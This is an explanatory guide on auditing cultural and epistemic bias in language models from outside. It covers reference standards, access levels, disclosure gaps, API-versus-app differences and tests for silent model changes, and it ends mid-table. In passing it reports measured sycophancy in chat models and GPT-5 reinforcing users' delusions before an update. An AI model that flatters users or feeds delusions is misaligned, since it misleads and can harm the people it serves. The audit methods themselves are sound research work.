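# Auditing cultural and epistemic bias in AI systems without access to documentation

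## What the auditor is looking for and which documents are missing

An AI audit examines an AI system against a stated standard, and is usually done by someone who had no part in building it. Audits for cultural and epistemic bias mostly test whether large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, favour some societies' values and some communities' knowledge over those of others. Auditors generally have to do this without inside access to the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products. An auditor with only this access can question a system and read its replies, but the developer keeps the records that would explain them.

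### Two kinds of bias

Cultural bias is a systematic tilt in a system's outputs towards the values, norms or customs of some cultures over others. For example, someone might ask an assistant in Spanish for the national emergency number, without naming a country, and get the reply "911". That is right for Mexico and the United States, but Spain uses 112. One wrong emergency number is only a mistake, and it takes a lean in the same direction over many questions to show a bias. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, tested 32 models on 44 such questions in 12 languages. In the eleven languages other than English, the models gave the American answer about half the time. Some of those answers were also correct for other countries that share American rules, but a model with no lean towards the United States would have given the American answer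 only about 26% of the time.

Epistemic bias is a systematic tilt in whose knowledge, sources and ways of explaining a system presents, omits or treats as credible. Philosophers discuss the wrong this can do to people under the name of epistemic injustice. For example, a pupil might ask a model for a short text about a famous physicist. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, made that request 100 times and found that models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, most often Einstein. This shows that the models' choices are narrow, even if every text is accurate. It shows bias in whose knowledge is presented only if the omissions follow a pattern, for instance if physicists from some parts of the world are left out more often than others. San Martín (2025), in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*,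 a paper on compilers of specialist glossaries, expects commercial models to favour the schools of thought of institutions in the Global North and underrepresent research from the Global South. San Martín bases this on the make-up of the training data and does not measure it.

Cultural and epistemic bias can each occur without the other. In the emergency-number case, the bias is cultural because the model assumes a particular country by default. Nobody disputes the Spanish number or discounts its source, and the model may even give that number when asked for it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models do better on culture-specific questions when the prompt names the culture than when the local language is the only clue. Kirsten and colleagues found epistemic bias that didn't involve any society's customs. They asked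 models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and every answer used Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs.

Fair treatment of groups also does not guarantee breadth of knowledge. Kirsten and colleagues give an abstract example in which three groups each hold several pieces of knowledge and a system presents one piece from each. The system treats the groups equally but omits most of what they know. An auditor who compares a model's values with those of many countries therefore learns little about its epistemic bias and needs a separate test for it.

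### Where a tilt can enter

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on a corpus, a very large body of text. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose the corpora they use. According to San Martín, the available evidence suggests that the largest component is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English made up 42.08% of one late-2025 release of that archive, followed by Russian at 6.48%. Researchers estimated that 51.3% of the content in a filtered version of the archive was on servers in the United States, while India had the next largest share at 3.4%. A server's location is a poor guide to an author's nationality, so these figures give only a rough idea of whose writing a model has learned from.

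Before training, developers select, filter and reweight this text. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes this as an indirect way of steering behaviour. Any rule for discarding "low-quality" pages relies on some idea of quality, and it can unintentionally reduce the share of text written in a dialect or published by a region's press. Training may then add to the imbalance, because a model favours probable continuations and so tends to reproduce the corpus's dominant patterns in an even higher proportion.

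The next stage is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then use preference optimisation, in which people or another AI system compare answers and the training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. The result depends heavily on who compares the answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) cites earlier findings that preference optimisation over-represents the majority's view when groups disagree.

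Researchers have found bias from both pre-training and post-training. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models, which have had no post-training, with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning raised the American tilt in every model family. The tuned models listed more possible answers per question, and the extra answer was very often the American one. But listing more answers also tended to reduce another bias, the favouring of large countries over small ones that share a language. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) traces a loss of cultural knowledge about the Middle East and North Africa to preference optimisation. The knowledge is present in the base model and survives supervised fine-tuning, but disappears from the answers at this step. The loss was 19.8 points greater for Algeria than for Palestine.

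By contrast, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models, which score answers during post-training, have value biases that go back to the pretraining corpus. Enough preference data narrowed the gaps between reward models built on different base models, but the biases were hard to override. The two sets of findings are compatible, since post-training can suppress some of what a model absorbed and leave other parts unchanged. An auditor who finds a bias therefore cannot assume which stage of training it came from.

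Deployment adds two further layers. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the provider or another company places before the user's message. These might require the assistant to use American units or avoid a political subject. Output filters are separate programs that check an answer and can block it before the user sees it. On the screen, a block by a filter can look identical to a refusal that the model learned in post-training.

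### The three documents

An auditor who had a model card, statistics on the training corpus and a log of refusals could learn much of this history. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, based on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. Companies now also publish system cards, which are meant to cover a whole product, though Brundage and colleagues note that model cards and system cards overlap in practice.

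An auditor can learn from a good model card which languages and users the developer had in mind, which bias tests the developer ran, and what weaknesses it found. If a card reports equal performance in Hindi and English, for example, an outsider can try to reproduce the result. But many products have cards with too little detail for this kind of check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that the cards and technical reports of several large companies omit even basic facts about the model, such as its size.

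Training-corpus statistics are counts of the text used to train a model, broken down by language, region, source and date. An auditor could use them to predict where a model should be weak before testing it, then check whether its answers fit the prediction. If a language is well represented in the corpus but the model still answers its speakers with American norms, a shortage of text in that language is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor would suspect the content of the text or post-training instead. Counts measure how much text came from a place, but not what the text said.

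A refusal log is the provider's record of requests its system declined, including the language, topic and reason if recorded. Without it, outsiders see refusals only of the prompts they thought to send. With it, an auditor could see what real users were refused and, given the total number of requests in each language, calculate refusal rates by language. The log could also distinguish refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. It is the most delicate of the three documents to share because it may contain users' own words, often on sensitive subjects.

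### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the most systematic record of what AI developers disclose. The 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. A company earns a point for each indicator on which its disclosure is specific enough. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

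The team scored AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. Seven of the companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public material. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, and Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the team had made the test stricter, with 55 new indicators and only 9 unchanged, and had added companies that scored badly. But these changes don't fully explain the decline. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower, and some withheld facts they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, gave the size of its corpus in 2024 but declined to in 2025.

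An auditor of bias will find the least documentation on training data. Companies averaged 15% on the five indicators for the properties of the data (size, languages, subject areas, outside access and replicability), and eight of the thirteen scored nothing. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned one point each, for size. Therefore only IBM and perhaps Writer, which earned two points, can have disclosed the mix of languages. Companies averaged 31% on the indicators for how they acquired their data. Only IBM gives outside parties such as auditors access to the data itself, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team.

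Disclosure about what happens after release is little better, at 25% for usage data and 29% for impact. Companies scored much higher on acceptable-use policies, at 69%. An auditor can therefore often read what users may not do with a system, but has almost no way to find out how often it refuses requests, or in which languages. The index has no indicator for this either. Its closest one covers statistics on how a company enforces its use policy.

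Google justified withholding information by citing the risk that outsiders might plant harmful material in its data sources, and Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is possible for at least one large company, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what is in a model. It is less clear whether a company with a mass consumer product could disclose as much.

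The newest edition listed on the project page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), is from December 2025, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the same study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its scores cover the companies' flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. The scores predate the penalties under the EU's AI Act, which requires a public summary of training content.

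### Grades of access

What an auditor can do about these gaps depends on the kind of access he or she has.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Question the finished product, with the provider's system prompt and filters in place | The system prompt, the exact model version, the source of a refusal |
| Developer interface (API) | Send thousands of prompts by program, write the system prompt, adjust the randomness of the answers | The layers that the consumer product adds, the corpus, the logs |
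| Open weights | Run the model privately, inspect its internal activity, retrain it | The corpus, the filtering rules, the record of real use |
| Full internal access | Read training data, logs and internal test results, interview staff | Whatever the company failed to record or holds back |

The weights in the third row are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A consumer account and a developer interface both give black-box access, which means the auditor can send inputs and read outputs but do nothing more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because it yields evidence about the actual system and because the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design. The paper adds that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only of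 the interface the auditor queried, because answers from a developer interface may differ from those of the consumer app, which has its own system prompt.

The main weakness is limited coverage. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that no sample of prompts can efficiently cover everything a user might type, so results depend on the evaluator's technique. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, but coverage is at least as difficult for bias, where slightly different wording may change the answer.

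Terms for access beyond black-box are used inconsistently. In that paper, "grey-box" means a partial view of the model's internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having the system prompts and logs of a running service, but not the internals. Schemes also differ on whether "white-box" access includes the training data. An audit report is therefore more useful if it lists what the auditor could see than if it only uses one of these labels.

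Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also want auditors to disclose their access and methods, since readers cannot otherwise interpret the results. They classify access to documentation, training data and internal test findings as "outside-the-box" access, separate from access to the model's internals. This distinction matters for bias audits because someone who has downloaded every weight of an open model may still not know which languages it was trained on, or which requests its provider's own service refuses.

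## Turning a complaint of bias into a testable claim

Many audits for bias begin with a complaint. Makura (2025) makes one in *What AI chatbots really think about Africa*, on behalf of Africa No Filter, an organisation that campaigns against stereotypes of the continent. Its team asked four chatbots questions such as "Is Africa a slum?" The chatbots rejected the crudest stereotypes, but the African news they recounted was overwhelmingly about war, coups and famine. An auditor cannot yet test whether this is bias, because the complaint has no point of comparison. The chatbots' answers might look biased compared with African newspapers but ordinary compared with their answers about news from Asia.

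To test the complaint that "the model is Western", an auditor must name a particular behaviour and a reference standard to compare it with. Researchers have often been vague about this. *Culture and bias in LLMs* (2024), from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a survey of 90 studies of culture in language models, none of which explicitly defined culture. Each study's test questions in effect served as its definition, so two studies could both report cultural bias while measuring different things.

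### What to compare the model with

For questions of value, the obvious standard is what a country's people think. There is no correct answer on whether adult children should live with their parents, but a survey can record how many people hold each view. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (2025) proposes scoring each of a model's answers by the share of survey respondents who chose it. If 60% of a community agree with a statement, a model that agrees scores 0.6. A model gets the highest score by siding with the majority every time, even if it never expresses a minority's view. Because a majority can be wrong about a fact, the proposal scores knowledge questions against one correct answer.

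Using national averages also assumes that a country is a sensible unit. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, surveyed the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on the team's measure, not much less than the 0.354 between cultures. The questionnaire was also barely better than guessing at predicting which of two values the same people would put first in a concrete situation, with an accuracy of about 53% against 50% for chance. National averages may be least informative in former colonies, where, as *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) points out, arbitrary borders forced together peoples with very different histories.

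Local judges can assess a whole answer, including its tone and what it leaves out. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset of values from around the world, asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. It asked about typicality rather than personal agreement because a small panel's own views cannot represent a nation's. But this assumes that people know what is typical. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) asked people in five countries to choose between following a custom and a personal preference, and found the least agreement when participants judged their own country. Yao and colleagues warn that people's reports about their own community can repeat stereotypes and lag behind changing values. Judges can also be hard to find. *PLURAL* could not recruit panels in Malaysia and Zimbabwe because its recruitment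 platform had too few people there.

Local-language newspapers, textbooks and encyclopedias show how a community describes itself, and an auditor can quote them. But using them as a standard assumes that communities express their views in their local language. That assumption often fails in Kenya, where English is the main language of government, media and schools, according to *Building African Voices* (2022). Other communities may have few local-language texts online. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, estimate that 27% of the world's languages are in vigorous use but have almost no digital presence.

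Local sources also reflect national narratives. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), models gave nearly the same answers in every language about the Holocaust in Romania. But the Hungarian answers differed sharply from the rest on the population history of Transylvania, which has belonged to both Hungary and Romania. An auditor who used Hungarian sources as the standard would find the Romanian answers biased, and vice versa.

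An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether a model treats similar cases the same way by using matched prompts, which are identical except for one feature, such as the country. The method assumes that this feature should make no difference, but sometimes it should. A model that gave the same emergency number for Spain and Mexico would treat them equally but misinform users in one of them. Borah and colleagues found that models let personal preferences override customs more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. This pattern could reflect a stereotype or real differences in how strictly societies enforce their norms.

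A matched prompt can also give too little information. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) criticizes NormAd-ETI, a set of etiquette questions covering 75 countries, because one version of each question supplies only the country, which is not enough to determine the answer. A difference between two countries on such a question may come from guesswork.

The last candidate is other models. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) sends the same questions to a target model and several others, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between the target's answers and the rest. This needs only black-box access and can be used on subjects with no agreed right answer. It works well for finding an outlier, such as a model that avoids a political topic the others discuss. However, the outlier may be the only model that is right, and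 Arbabi and Kerschbaum accept that they can make no claim when the models don't differ. This is a serious limit for cultural bias, because models can share the same one. The models that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested shared an American lean, and comparing them only with each other would have hidden much of it.

Auditors can also introduce bias when they write the standard down. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) took material on disputed events from Wikipedia and other historical sources, and used language models to draft some of the national viewpoints, which the researchers then revised. A reference made this way may share the bias it is supposed to detect. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) did not involve professional historians, but it published every pair of reference accounts so that others could challenge them. Any audit of contested history should publish its reference accounts too,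 since doing so takes almost no effort.

### Epistemic injustice

Complaints about whose knowledge a model credits often draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose 2007 book described epistemic injustice as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower" (quoted in *The Inconsistency Critique*, 2026). One of the two forms Fricker distinguished is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about foul tap water until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

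In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that some people need to understand and explain their own experience. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) repeats Fricker's example of women in the 1960s who were sexually harassed at work but had no name for it. Kay and colleagues note the criticism that Fricker gave too little credit to Black feminist scholars, who had explored similar ideas earlier.

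Kay and colleagues extend both forms to generative AI. A model can repeat the prejudices in its training data to a huge audience, and people can use it to fabricate material that discredits a group. It can also lack the concepts to interpret some people's experiences, or give some groups worse access to information than others. Khanna and Li apply the theory to languages, counting it as testimonial injustice when a model processes Swahili less well than English, and as hermeneutical injustice when its isiZulu training text has no words for dinosaurs or evolution. The Swahili example stretches the concept because Fricker's listener is prejudiced, whereas the model may just have had little Swahili in its training data. The user is worse off either way, but an auditor would need different evidence to show prejudice than to show a lack of data.

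A closer test of testimonial injustice keeps a text fixed and changes only its apparent source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models select news stories with the outlets' names visible or hidden. Showing the names changed the selection, and most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Telling the models to avoid bias did little to change this. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that models prefer institutions to individuals when the two conflict, although repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this.

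Preferring institutional sources is often sensible, so the preference alone does not prove an injustice. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) argues that trust in institutions is generally good, but that marginalised individuals can be more credible where institutions reproduce society's inequalities. To test for bias, an auditor would therefore need pairs of sources with equally good records but different identities.

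To test for hermeneutical injustice, the auditor can check whether a model uses a community's concepts unprompted and, if not, whether it can explain them on request. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, asked four chatbots four questions about development and found that the answers left out explanations from the Global South. As they acknowledge, models can write about African thinkers when asked, but a user has to know enough to ask.

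Some forms of injustice can't be measured from a model's outputs. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists "testimonial smothering", in which people hold back what they know because they expect a hostile reception. If someone has stopped asking a chatbot about traditional medicine after several dismissive replies, there is no new prompt to audit, so the auditor would have to interview users.

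### Accuracy and equal representation

One could object that such an audit puts balance ahead of truth, since a model that gives equal space to communities' conflicting accounts of a fact will tell users some things that are false. Lockwood is open to this objection because she or he treats bias as a reflection of whose knowledge a system contains, not as an error, and asks developers to add perspectives instead of pursuing neutrality, which Lockwood considers impossible. Lockwood does not want neutrality between all views, and gives society's condemnation of human trafficking as a bias worth keeping, but somebody still has to decide which biases to keep.

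Kirsten and colleagues avoid much of the conflict between diversity and accuracy by counting diversity only among valid answers. Naming a wider range of physicists, for example, does not make an answer less accurate. However, they rely on an outside judge to decide which answers are valid and do not specify who that should be. On a contested piece of history, the dispute then becomes about who should judge.

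Another reply is that excluding people makes knowledge less accurate. Kay and colleagues argue that unjust disbelief deprives everyone of information. Flint is a good example, because officials there ignored evidence that residents had. This is a strong reason to examine excluded accounts, but not to assume they are true.

An auditor can separate facts from emphasis. Whether colonial forces tortured detainees has to be settled by evidence, and opinion polls in the former colony or the colonizing country are irrelevant. Accurate histories can still differ in which events they emphasize. Where historians disagree about the facts, the auditor can test whether the model reports the disagreement.

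### Hypotheses from the people affected

Auditors can only test for biases they have thought of. Much research on bias in hiring concerns race, for instance, but an Indian applicant may be more worried about caste. MBZUAI describes a study in which researchers had eight models generate 1,920 conversations about job applicants, specifying either a race or a caste for each applicant. OpenAI's models did better than the open-source models, which produced more harmful conversations about caste. A test that covered only race would have missed this.

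McKenna and Tshuma, two South African academics, included their own names in their prompts. When they asked for a story in which Nompilo Tshuma gets out of bed, the character lived in a poor area and came from a family that had made sacrifices. A character called Schalk, an Afrikaner name, had a bursary and an engineering society to join. An auditor from elsewhere might not have known which names to compare. The study used only 112 prompts, with one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, so it is better for generating hypotheses than for measuring bias.

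Crowd audits collect such judgements on a larger scale. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a crowd audit of LLM agents, which are language models that take actions for a user. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political ideologies, with 20 personas per group. Each persona chose between two actions in an everyday situation, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The situations were based on the American Time Use Survey, which records how Americans spend their days. The researchers then measured the gap between the group that chose an action most often and the group that chose it least. In one scenario, 25% of very conservative personas completed the census online, while all the other personas did, a gap of 75 percentage points.

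The team kept 506 cases with statistically significant gaps. This figure does not show how common such gaps are, because the researchers discarded scenarios with small gaps and generated replacements. They also did not adjust the significance tests for the repeated attempts.

Next, 500 US adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases, drawn from 306 of the 506, picking the case in each pair that more deserved a review. Individuals who saw the same pair picked the same case only 52.9% of the time. Together, though, their choices gave 70 cases a clearly high or low priority, compared with about 17 when the researchers randomly shuffled the choices. The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, and the size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. Participants gave more weight to cases with high stakes and to those in which every persona in a group made the same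 choice.

The crowd noticed things that a ranking by gap size would have missed. One participant objected that a scenario about a fishing tournament made Native Americans look less sociable than Hispanic people. But participants also accepted stereotypes that they found believable. Female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant complained that this portrayed women as fearful, while another thought it realistic. In effect, the first expected equal treatment, and the second expected the model to match how women behave, or how the participant supposed they do. An auditor who collects complaints should ask which standard each person has in mind.

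The participants were US adults from an online panel, and the team did not specifically recruit members of the groups portrayed. This may help explain why participants gave low priority to gender identity, including in a case where every non-binary persona insisted on making its own name tag. The study also shows that comparing models can reveal little. When the researchers repeated the 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices followed the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases, respectively.

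### A worked example: Kenyan history

Suppose a teacher in Nairobi complains that an assistant tells Kenyan history from a British viewpoint. *The Shortcomings of AI* (Kaufmann, 2024), an article in an undergraduate history journal, makes a related complaint about an essay that ChatGPT wrote on Mau Mau, the 1950s uprising against British rule. The essay described the seizure of land and the use of torture and executions, and did not defend the British. Kaufmann objected that it left out the oaths that bound people to the movement, grouped the Kikuyu, the uprising's main ethnic group, under "indigenous people", and ignored class conflict and gender. Some of these faults would be hard to avoid in any two-page summary, and one essay cannot establish a pattern. The essay also made a bad mistake that does not favour the British. It referred to a "Land Apportionment Act of 1951", apparently confusing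 Kenya with Southern Rhodesia, which passed an act of that name in 1930.

To test the teacher's complaint, the auditor has to break "viewpoint" down into features that a reader can observe. The University of Waikato's *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* does this for AI images of New Zealand's past, in which the land before colonisation is an empty wilderness, Captain Cook is a calm civiliser and Māori are peripheral figures. The Kenyan complaint could become these four claims:

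| Claim | Reference standard | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's factual errors about Mau Mau mostly favour the colonial government | Archives and published research, on points where historians agree | Errors favour the two sides about equally often |
| It recommends a smaller share of Kenyan authors than Kenyan universities do | Reading lists from history courses at several Kenyan universities | The share is about the same as on the lists, or higher |
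| Its accounts are closer to the colonial government's view than Kenyan schoolbooks are | Ratings by Kenyan historians of differing views, who don't know which passages came from the assistant | The historians place its passages no closer to the colonial view than the schoolbooks' |
| It gives more space to the colonial power's reasons when the subject is Kenya than when it is Algeria | Equal treatment, using matched questions about Algeria's war of independence from France | The colonial power's reasons take up about the same share of both accounts |

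The comparison with Algeria separates a British viewpoint from a general colonial one. If the two accounts match, the assistant might still favour both colonial powers, which the historians' ratings could reveal. If the accounts differ, the auditor has to consider whether real differences between the wars explain why.

Word counts could give a quick first indication of bias before the historians start reading. *LLMpedia* (2026) has lists for Dutch rule in Southeast Asia, with approving words such as "civilizing", critical ones such as "plunder", and words that indicate indigenous agency. A Kenyan version would need local terms, such as "Kikuyu" in place of "Javanese". But the approving list includes "trade" and "administration", which are also common in hostile accounts, so the historians' ratings should take precedence over the counts.

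Kenyan sources are not neutral either. Kaufmann suggests that the story of Mau Mau as a source of national unity served Kikuyu political interests after independence, and notes that many Kikuyu opposed the uprising. The panel should include historians who disagree about this history, and the auditor should publish their individual ratings as well as the average.

Finally, before seeing any answers, the auditor has to decide how large a difference still counts as "about the same". Arbabi and Kerschbaum set a margin within which they treat differences between models as unimportant, and a similar margin would work here. Without one, an auditor who asked only a few questions and found no significant difference might wrongly conclude that the claim was false. If the auditor decides that a gap of five percentage points in the share of Kenyan authors is too small to matter, the results refute the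 second claim only if they rule out a larger shortfall.

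## Fixing the system under test and planning the queries

The teacher in Nairobi probably uses the assistant in a browser or a phone app. An auditor with a thousand questions will usually write a program to send them through the developer interface (API). The app and the API can give different answers under the same model name, so the auditor has to decide which one the claims are about.

### How a chat product differs from the API

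A chat product may add search results, notes from earlier conversations and the user's approximate location to a question, in addition to applying the provider's system prompt and filters. An API request contains little beyond what the auditor puts in it. The added context can determine the result of a cultural bias test. If someone in Madrid asks a chat product for the emergency number, the product may use the location and answer "112", while the same model might answer "911" through the API.

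Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured the difference for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026 they sent questions from nine standard tests to each product and to its closest API equivalent, within seconds of each other, and repeated every question five times. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The gap reached 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% against 93.9%), so anyone using the API scores to choose the less biased model for ChatGPT users would have chosen the wrong one.

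The team then tried to make the API behave like the product. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers about as variable as the product's but hardly changed the gap in accuracy. Adjusting the randomness of the answers had no significant effect, and adjusting the amount of reasoning mattered in only one case they tried. Providers don't reveal exactly which model their products use, so part of the gap may come from different models.

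An auditor can't correct for the gap with a fixed adjustment either, because its direction varies. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), three of four models were more sycophantic in the chat interface than through the API. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on moral questions, with a sycophancy rate of 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in its chat interface. The study warns that findings about a model's cultural alignment may also depend on the access mode. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models by both routes and found lower hostility scores through the API. The results of value surveys used in audits could also differ between the two routes.

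The route also affects whose knowledge a system presents. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 with web search switched on, three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. Repeated answers from the same route shared 17–18% of their cited web pages, while answers from different routes shared 10.9%. The medical content differed much less, so this problem affects an audit of the sources a system cites more than an audit of the facts it gives. But the route can also affect the facts. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a version of Grok gave a pseudo-scientific claim a score of about 75 through the API and a little less on the web in November 2025. In another round of testing, the API score was still 75, but the web score averaged 5.5, with many zeros.

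### A dispute over election answers

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good faced this problem before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), by its founder Page Gardner, covers 151,872 answers from seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

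In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, NPR (November 2026) reported Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the web. To judge that reply, readers need to know how many questions the testers repeated on the web, on which dates, and the error rate on each interface. The same doubt applies to Gardner's report that 32% of Spanish answers about voting were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If some of those answers came from a developer interface, Spanish speakers using the app might see a different rate.

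Companies had made the same objection in 2024, after journalists at Proof News tested five models through APIs. For a follow-up article, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, the journalists put six of the questions to four consumer chatbots. Gemini now told users to search Google, and Meta AI sent them to a government website. Through the API, Claude and GPT-4 had answered inaccurately when asked whether a Texas voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls. Both companies' chatbots correctly said that Texas bans such clothing near polling places, but neither sent users to the voting-information site its maker had promised. The comparison is imperfect because about two months had passed and the journalists had already shown the companies the questions.

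An auditor can prepare for this objection by putting a random sample of the questions to the consumer product while querying the API, and publishing both sets of results. The provider should not have seen the questions before.

### Updates without notice

Providers also change their systems without telling anyone. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In October 2025 they repeated part of another team's August test of GPT-5, using the same API and the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. An auditor who asked about Kenya in August and Algeria in October could have mistaken an update like this for a bias.

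Mixing the order of the questions prevents this mistake. If every batch contains questions about both countries, an update to the system affects the answers about both. The auditor will still want to know whether the system changed, since the results may describe a version that no longer exists.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. It asks whether two endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, give answers from the same distribution. The auditor sends both endpoints the same 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, and scores the similarity of every pair of answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The test statistic is

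(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If endpoints A and B serve the same model, an answer from A resembles answers from B as much as it resembles other answers from A, and the result is close to zero. To see how far from zero it could fall by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between A and B many times and recalculates the result each time. If the original result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, that indicates the endpoints differ.

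In simulations the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration, such as a compressed or watermarked model, about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights. Eleven differed, and each check cost less than a dollar. Models such as Claude have no published weights, but the auditor can compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. Running the test before and after the main round of questions would detect many of the changes made in between. It would not show whether a change affected bias, and it could also flag a new default setting.

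Later tests are cheaper or deal with particular problems:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint under test. It ranks that answer among several from a trusted copy of the model, so it works for models with open weights.
- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the answers, and then repeats those prompts. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best black-box methods, which makes it the most practical choice for watching a closed model over several months.
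- *KBF* (2026) is for auditors who buy access through a reseller, which might secretly supply a cheaper model. It identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. Across 16 endpoints it caught all 155 substitutions that would have been worth a reseller's while, with no false alarms in 16 controls.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) detects resellers that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. An honest change of settings shifts all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves a few that look very unlike the advertised model.

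An auditor can't use any of these tests to determine whether API results on bias hold for the consumer product. A comparison of the two would probably find a difference, if only because the product has its own system prompt. The auditor has to put the audit's questions to both the API and the product to find out whether that difference changes the answers.

### What to record for each query

Since an outsider can't reconstruct these conditions afterwards, the auditor should save them with every answer.

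| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
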